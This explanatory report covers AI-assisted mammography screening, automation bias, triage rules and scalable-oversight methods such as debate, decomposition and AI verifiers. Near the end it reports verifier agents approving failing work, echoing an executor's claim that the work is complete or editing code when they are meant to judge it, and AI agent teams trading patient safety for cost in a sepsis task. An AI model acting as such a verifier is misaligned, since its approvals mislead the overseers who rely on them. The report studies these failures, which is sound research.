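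Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were supposed to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. Difficult cases in both groups could go to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

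| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

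Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The true increase in cancers found could be from about 9% to 51%. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the time saved may be more or less than 44%.

Removing the second reader from most scans cannot itself have revealed more cancers, so the gain must have come from the scores and marks, which the trial did not test separately. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert when reading high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 39% of the women whose scans the software had flagged as extra-high risk. Two readers with the same AI support might have found even more cancers, but the trial had no such group.

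Interval cancers are the better test of triage, because they include cancers that a second reader might have caught. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed narrowly. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, although *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, an article on the news site ecancer, describes it as a reduction that AI brought about.

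The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may help some women later, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The higher sensitivity does not distinguish between these cases, because every cancer found counts as a success. It is somewhat reassuring that both groups had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

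### The German study: an alert after the radiologist decides

In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues studied a different arrangement at 12 German screening sites, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Every scan still had two readers, but each radiologist could choose whether to use software called Vara. In the AI group of 260,739 women, at least one of the two readers used it.

The software sorted scans into three categories. It tagged a little over half as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before opening the scan. It classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this at first. If a radiologist called one of these scans unsuspicious, an alert appeared, showing the suspicious area and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. The software showed no assessment for the remaining scans.

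After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3, although this difference could be due to chance.

These comparisons are weaker than MASAI's because the researchers did not randomly assign scans to be read with or without AI. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious scans. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers noticed the switching during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it, and their checks suggest that the correction worked.

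The records of individual alerts show the software's contribution more directly. Radiologists at first dismissed 2,233 of the scans that it found highly suspicious. After seeing the alert, they changed their assessment of 1,077 scans, and 204 of the women in this group turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other reader might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

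### Before or after the first reading

A late alert makes the radiologist commit to a reading before seeing the AI's result, so the radiologist cannot anchor on it. In PRAIM, the alert could only lead radiologists to change a reading from "normal" to "suspicious", which risks a false alarm. A low score shown at the start can lead them to dismiss a cancer they have seen.

The drawback of a late alert is that it saves no time on the first reading. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans with an alert, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Few scans trigger an alert, so the extra time adds little to the total workload.

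In the trauma simulation, by contrast, late advice had little effect because many providers had moved on to the next case or kept their first answer. The German software interrupted radiologists when their assessment differed from its own and prompted them to decide again. They changed their assessment in 48% of cases. The two tasks are very different, but an alert that people must answer seems less likely to go unnoticed than advice on a screen.

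A group can also bring in the AI at the arbitration stage. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to the consensus conference even when both radiologists had cleared it. This addresses the conference's main weakness, which is that cancers missed by both readers never reach it.

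In PRAIM, radiologists saw the software's "normal" tag as advice before they judged a scan, which may have made them less careful. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the group without AI, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had also judged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if radiologists searched less thoroughly after seeing the tag.

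In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises colleagues to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. Researchers have not settled whether this order is best. Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that further studies are comparing AI support shown immediately with support shown only on request.

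### When the score is wrong

Several experiments have tested how wrong AI advice affects radiologists who see it while they read. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with a suggested rating for each from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%.

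Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%.

When an AI misses a cancer, readers can become more likely to miss it too, even though the AI displays nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's national screening program examine 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these scans when readers used AI, 0.44 instead of 0.47,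 so they may have searched less actively.

False marks did much less damage. On 14 scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with AI and only 21% without it. Low scores may have reassured readers even when they came with a mark. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three areas on a normal scan but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on this scan without AI, but only two did with it.

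A second reader and a consensus meeting did not solve the problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand had three radiologists take 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer, through the complete process, first without AI and later with it. The second reader could not see the first reader's result, but in the AI round both saw the AI's scores.

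| After double reading and consensus | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader, out of 379 | 318 | 295 |
| Cancers recalled after consensus | 307 | 284 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared, out of 379 | 255 | 326 |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. The consensus meeting dropped 11 flagged cancers both with AI and without it, so the whole net loss of 23 came from scans that neither reader flagged and that therefore never reached the meeting. Two readers who see the same score are no longer fully independent.

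The AI did harm here, but it also spared many healthy women a recall. On its own, it would have flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and it moved the radiologists' rates toward those figures. The threshold for flagging a scan therefore affects the decisions of people who see the result as well as the AI's own performance.

The radiologists' behavior also depended on which scans they had to read. The original screening program had recalled only 61% of these cancers, while the radiologists in the experiment recalled 81% even without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists gradually realized how common cancer was in this set and became more suspicious. Triage is designed to put most of the cancers in one pile, so someone who reads only the low-risk pile may come to expect no cancer and miss more of the cancers in it.

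A radiologist may also judge the scan correctly but still follow the AI when choosing treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which radiology residents were given AI risk estimates that sometimes contradicted the evidence. When the estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right category for the scan, they changed the treatment plan to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time.

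All these experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening program would, so they show how people respond to AI errors but not how often those errors occur. As a rough calculation, if the AI misses a tenth of all cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. The AI makes up for this if it raises sensitivity on the other nine-tenths by more than about 3.6 points. MASAI's overall results suggest that the gains in that trial were at least as large as the losses, but women whose cancers the AI missed may still have been worse off.

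### When to automate, advise or leave people alone

Radiologists still looked at every scan in both screening studies. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) study when a case needs human review at all, and test their answer on fact-checking. An August 2026 update adds results for a newer AI model.

In their first experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by the language model GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true.

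Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. Someone who always follows the AI will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x*, and can also do some research, gives the right answer. The aim is to get as many answers right as possible, which leads to the following rule:

- Let the AI decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).
- Give the other cases to people. Show them the prediction if the average of *V*(*x*) over those cases is higher than *V*(*x̄*), where *x̄* is the average of *x* over the same cases.
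- Let people judge unaided if it is not higher, or if the gain is too small to be worth the trouble.

The second condition compares people who see each prediction with people who see none. The first group is right with probability *V*(*x*), which varies from case to case. The second group knows only that a share *x̄* of the statements in their pile are true, so they are right with probability *V*(*x̄*). Showing people the predictions can never lower their average accuracy if the graph of *V* curves upward like a bowl, as it roughly did in the experiment.

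For a statement with *x* = 0.81, the AI alone would be right 81% of the time and people who saw its prediction about 79%, so the AI should decide. At *x* = 0.5, the AI would be right only 50% of the time, while people were right 62% of the time, so a person should decide. The two were equally accurate at *x* = 0.33 and *x* = 0.69, so a person should decide cases between those values and the AI should decide the rest.

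Suppose a person gets two statements, one just inside each boundary. With the predictions, the person is right about 67% of the time on the first and 69% on the second, an average of 68%. Without them, the person knows only that about half of such statements are true and is right about 62% of the time. Showing the predictions therefore raises accuracy by six percentage points. The gain is much smaller for two statements that both have an *x* near 0.5, because the person then learns almost nothing from the predictions.

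A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI's prediction, since they could always follow it. The first part of the rule matters because real people sometimes do worse. Participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they knew or had found themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

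They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with *x* = 1 than on one with *x* = 0.5, yet they still trusted their own conclusions too much. The reduced effort had only a small effect on accuracy.

A second experiment, with 2,000 people, tested the rule's predictions.

| Who decides | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
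| People decide everything unaided | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see all predictions | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the predictions | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

*Times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody checked.*

Dividing the statements gave better results than having people check everything and took less than half the time. The two versions of triage performed equally well, within the margin of error, so a group that finds it awkward to show predictions could leave them out. It should then automate slightly more cases, those with *x* below about 0.39 or above 0.68.

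The radiologists in the earlier experiments seemed to trust AI too much, while these participants trusted it too little. The same person can do both, since the mammography experiments concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong, while the rule depends on the average over all cases with the same score. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier research in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, though they did so because they distrusted the AI, not because they overrated themselves.

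Before a screening program can use the rule, its aim has to change to give a missed cancer far more weight than a false alarm, which the method allows. Only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening detects, so calling every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,700 or so women whose scans the AI had tagged normal. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, finding each one took about 84 hours of one radiologist's time, or twice that with two readers, and about 95 recalls.

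Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read those scans. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, close to the actual 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5%. But this calculation includes only the cancers that radiologists found, so it leaves out any that both they and the AI missed.

### Mistakes the AI makes with confidence

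Triage directs attention to the cases that the AI scores as uncertain or high-risk, so it cannot catch an error that the AI makes with high confidence. Even if the AI is well calibrated, a statement with a 0.95 probability of being true has a one in 20 chance of being false, and under the rule nobody checks it.

A better AI does not necessarily mean fewer of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the rule would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people behaved as they had in 2024. With web access, Sol alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. People would still judge 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but their help would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

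If people get about 65% of their share right, then per 100 statements, triage with GPT-4o leaves roughly 16 errors among those people judge and eight among those the AI decides alone. With Sol, the better model, people's share contains only about five errors because far fewer cases are uncertain. The AI's share still contains about eight because Sol's lower error rate applies to many more statements. Some of these errors are not real, since 12 of the 20 apparent Sol mistakes that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

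Breast screening has the same weakness. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the scores an AI model gave to scans of women who turned out to have cancer. Version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 87% of screen-detected cancers but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the scan, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

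As with merged code, a group can look for these errors by re-checking a random sample. This works well for fact-checking. In the calculation for Sol, about one in ten of the automated statements is wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about ten errors. Missed cancers are too rare for this to work well with mammograms. At the rate radiologists found in PRAIM's group without AI, 0.23 cancers per 1,000 scans, a sample of 1,000 scans tagged normal would contain no such cancer about 80% of the time. A screening program has to follow up all the women and count the cancers that appear later, as MASAI did. Its final results came out three years after the last women in the trial had their scans.

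## What the cases imply for scalable oversight

Fact-checkers can look up the answer, and the people who run a screening program eventually find out which women had cancer. People who supervise an advanced AI system may never find out whether its work was correct, because the work is too hard for them to check or there is too much of it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such systems anyway. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) asks whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system without being able to reproduce its reasoning.

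Overseers' mistakes matter most during training. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that would get higher ratings. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, training makes such answers more common.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest coping with a large number of outputs. That volume may be the more urgent problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. It also notes that no leading AI developer has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, mostly on questions whose answers the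 researchers knew and the checkers did not.

### One step at a time

A group can split a task that is too large for one person into steps small enough to check. If nobody needs to see more than one step, the number of checkers can grow with the task. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this idea, called decomposition, with human participants and no AI.

In Ought's experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. They saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought combined several people's estimates for each step and accepted a claim only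 if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, Ought could classify 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%), accepting 10 of the 24 true ones and one of the 25 false ones. But it chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the results, and two other rules were only 59% and 55% accurate.

The results depended so much on the rule because people who judged the same step often disagreed widely. Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. Under one rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them judges had overlooked a lack of evidence for part of the claim. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but not that its politics were the reason. The opposing expert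 could reply only with quotations, which couldn't show that this evidence was missing.

Intelligence reviewers face the same difficulty when the right answer is "none", because they can confirm it only if they know all the relevant material. Decomposing the task leaves each checker without that wider knowledge.

Requiring every step to pass also makes long arguments hard to accept. If judges independently accept 90% of valid steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 40 steps passes less than 2%. Repeating each judgment would help but would take more labor. The fullest arguments already took 1,552 judgments, about 32 for each review, although a review was about a page long.

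In the hidden-profile experiments, groups decided better when a facilitator helped each member share what only that member knew. Ought's judges worked in isolation by design, so the experiment did not test whether sharing information would have helped them.

AI can now divide up the work itself. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Gemini split each task into subtasks, suggest answers where it was confident and leave the rest to a person. On one set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Across all the tasks, on the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, panels of three people were right 36% of the time with no help but only 22% of the time with this help. The comparison is observational, so other differences may have contributed, but anchoring on the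 suggested answers would explain the gap well.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need several kinds of expertise. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such answers.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the organizer picks one of these specialists at random and asks whether the right answer is in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" eliminates one wrong answer. Because the specialist is chosen at random, the eliminated answer is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones.

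If the AI is right, it never picks the answer that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it picks that answer with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the share of the "no" questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer. Then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose there are 400 questions with four options each. The specialists will say "yes" to about 100 and "no" to about 300. If the AI avoids the ruled-out option on 270 of those 300, *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The "yes" answers give a separate estimate. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points for the "yes" estimate, about 5.2 for the "no" estimate, and about 3.4 for the two combined.

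A "no" contains less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of *n* full answers takes *n*(1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) "no" answers, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the share of the time the AI is right. In the example, that is about four "no" answers per full answer, but it rises to 71 if there are 16 options and the AI is right only 20% of the time.

Yin and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern. On a set of exam questions, estimates from 300 "no" answers averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from the full answer key, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 12 points. Combining them with full answers reduced this to under two points. An automated search guided by the "no" answers also found AI agents that outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

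Yin and colleagues generated the "yes" and "no" answers from answer keys rather than asking specialists, so their experiments did not test how accurately real specialists would answer. The formula magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the "no" answers in the example wrongly ruled out the right option, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61%.

The inspection experiments give a reason to expect such mistakes, since people tend to miss what they rarely find. With 16 fields, the correct reply is "no" 15 times out of 16, and a busy specialist could start giving it without much thought. An organizer could measure this by mixing in questions with known answers. Cases that fall between two fields are another risk, because each specialist may leave them to the other. When intelligence agencies coordinate an assessment, all the specialists read the whole draft, so they have a better chance of noticing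 such cases.

The method estimates how often an AI is right but does not identify most of the wrong answers. It can help a group decide how much to trust a system, but the group needs other checks to catch errors in a particular piece of work.

### Letting two AI systems argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, much as a devil's advocate does in a small group. The debaters can also narrow a hard question to a disagreement the judge can settle.

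Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge may question the AI. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time.

Two experiments with human judges support debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge had at most about 600 words to read.

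| Experiment | Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but in the second, the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement after the debate, to see whether they had learned something more general. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

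The weighted vote did better, as pooling separate judgments generally does. Discussion among judges was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, minority members who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. The COMPAS experiment similarly suggested that groups whose members think differently defer less to an AI.

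That experiment and the logic puzzles also suggest that discussion works best when somebody can show that an answer is right. There is some evidence that this applies to debate. Carro and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters could draw on a text the judge had not seen. Without such a text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

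Replacing human judges with AI would save labor, but a method that works with human judges may not work with AI judges. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

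Proofs that debate works under certain assumptions usually treat the verifier as an algorithm that needs only a few human judgments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the verifier, so its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The monitoring experiments suggest that people's error rates depend on whether someone else is checking, what they have already seen and how much other work they have. A guarantee based on one person working alone in a quiet laboratory may therefore not hold for a busy team.

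### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

An AI can also help the checker look things up. Jain and colleagues tested this by having people rate 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence.

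They then applied a triage rule like the one in the fact-checking experiments. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and people judged the other 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
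| AI if confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its evidence | 91.3% |

People's accuracy depended on which parts of the AI's output they saw. In a separate comparison on the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% with the AI's search results and quotations. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better if the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. Showing one argument for each verdict, like a short debate, made no detectable difference, possibly because people ignored the arguments.

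Time and practice, as well as the evidence, may have contributed to the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Raters in the first, unaided experiment took 2.4 minutes per sentence. Those who saw the evidence took about four minutes, although their sentences were harder and they had more to read. In a later round, more practiced raters reached 90.3% under the same triage rule without any help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. A team may therefore need to change the help it gives checkers as they gain experience.

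The gain also took a lot of human time. Moving from the AI's 87.7% to 91.3% meant correcting a net of about 69 sentences. With five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences, at four minutes a rating, people spent roughly 100 hours, or about an hour and a half per corrected sentence. That may be worthwhile for a set of answers that developers will use to test many models, but hardly for everyday output.

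In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people see the AI's answer every time. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI, an older OpenAI model, answered 75% of them correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

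In the first study, 192 people spent about seven minutes on each of four questions. They answered, talked to the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the AI's 75%. Half also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

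In the second study, 106 freelancers aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the AI's answer. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. In total, participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. They also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims may have strengthened people's belief in its conclusion.

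Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored lower than nearly everyone. The group is too small to show that hiding the AI's answer helps.

These results qualify the finding that extra time helps people reject bad advice. In the experiment on predicting whether students would pass a course, people had practiced the task and had reason to doubt the altered predictions. Recchia's participants knew little about the subjects, and time spent looking for support for a wrong answer can strengthen people's belief in it. Neither of Recchia's studies varied the time available, so we don't know whether a deadline would have reduced or increased the bias.

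Recchia and colleagues also criticize the usual comparison with consultancy. A real AI gives the answer it considers best, which is usually right, so people who simply accept it can do well. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than with a modern AI that chose its own answer. Carro's later experiment did not settle this, because it also assigned the consultant's position.

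Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether people and AI can correct each other's mistakes. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them realistic oversight tasks such as spotting deceptive answers or unsafe plans by AI agents. They chose tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes. Panels of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The panels and the model often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

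Help from the AI made people less useful as a check on it. One version showed Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. They also recognized 81% of the unsafe plans with the help, compared with 90% without it. Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on questions that Sonnet got right, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the loss.

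Choosing between the human and AI answers after the fact did not work either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with AI. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the human or always using the AI, whichever was better on that task. Jain and colleagues' confidence measure worked better because it separated out sentences on which people clearly beat the AI. Triage therefore needs testing on each new kind of task.

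The results still give a reason to keep people involved. The correlation between human and AI errors was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. A second checker adds more when its mistakes differ from the first checker's, as in the worked example of analysts who miss the same errors. In this study, human errors differed more from an AI's than a second AI's errors did, but only when people worked without the AI's suggestions.

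### AI agents as verifiers

If people cannot check everything, AI agents could do some of the checking. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents on tasks such as fixing software. A planner could read the full requirements but not change any files. An executor did the work with only a summary of the requirements. A verifier could read the requirements and the executor's work, and had to approve or reject it. The system enforced these limits, so no agent could do all three jobs.

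Kim and colleagues report that verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed an automatic test, but this rate leaves out runs in which the verifier gave no verdict. The researchers tried 27 combinations of models on 25 tasks, three times each, for a total of 2,025 runs. The verifier gave no verdict in 942 of them. Of the other 1,083, about 777 failed the automatic test, and verifiers approved 384 of those. If all the runs without a verdict count as failing work that the verifier did not approve, the rate falls to 22.3%.

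The 49.4% measures the quality of the verdicts, while the 22.3% is closer to the rate at which the team sent out failing work with an approval. The share of approvals that were wrong is more useful to someone receiving the work. About 306 runs with a verdict passed the test, so even if the verifiers had approved all of them, more than half of all approvals would have gone to failing work.

False accepts had three common patterns. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, some repeated the executor's statement that the work was complete, and others started editing the code instead of judging it. The first two resemble the habits of second inspectors who can see a reliable partner's results. Hiding the executor's account until the verifier has run its own tests might help, but Kim and colleagues did not try this. They suggest requiring evidence with each approval. A log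 of the files each verifier opened would also show whether it had looked at the evidence.

In a separate experiment, teams scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier. Every agent in that experiment was Gemini-3 Flash, so the result may not apply to other verifiers. As a verifier, Gemini-3 Flash approved 77% of the failing work on which it gave a verdict, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. An organization could therefore test several models as verifiers on work with known faults before relying on one.

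Kim and colleagues also ran a small pilot with 18 people, who completed 40 sessions alone, in human teams or with AI agents.

| Who worked on the task | Sessions | Median time | Median recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 | 11 minutes | 6 |
| One person with two AI agents | 17 | 3 minutes | 2 |
| Three people | 11 | 26 minutes | 39 |

The 32 surveys from the human teams let members name more than one cause of failure. They named time pressure 17 times, information missing between roles 14 times and missed verification four times. These answers don't show that people verified better than the agents, because a person who approves faulty work usually doesn't know it, which makes a survey a poor way to count false accepts. The study reports no human rate to compare with the 49.4%.

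The sessions that paired a person with agents are closer to scalable oversight, and people in them spent very little time checking. They approved the work in 16 of 17 sessions, although the average score on the automatic checks was 79%. Some of those approvals may have been correct, and the sample is tiny. But people can't verify much with two recorded actions in three minutes, and the result fits the research sprint, where AI produced output faster than people could take it in.

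### A check that belongs to nobody

A team of agents can also go wrong when each agent does its assigned part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents that all used the same Claude model. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message each other.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

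Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the target because they think it reflects how a fully informed decision-maker with the right values would weigh the two goals.

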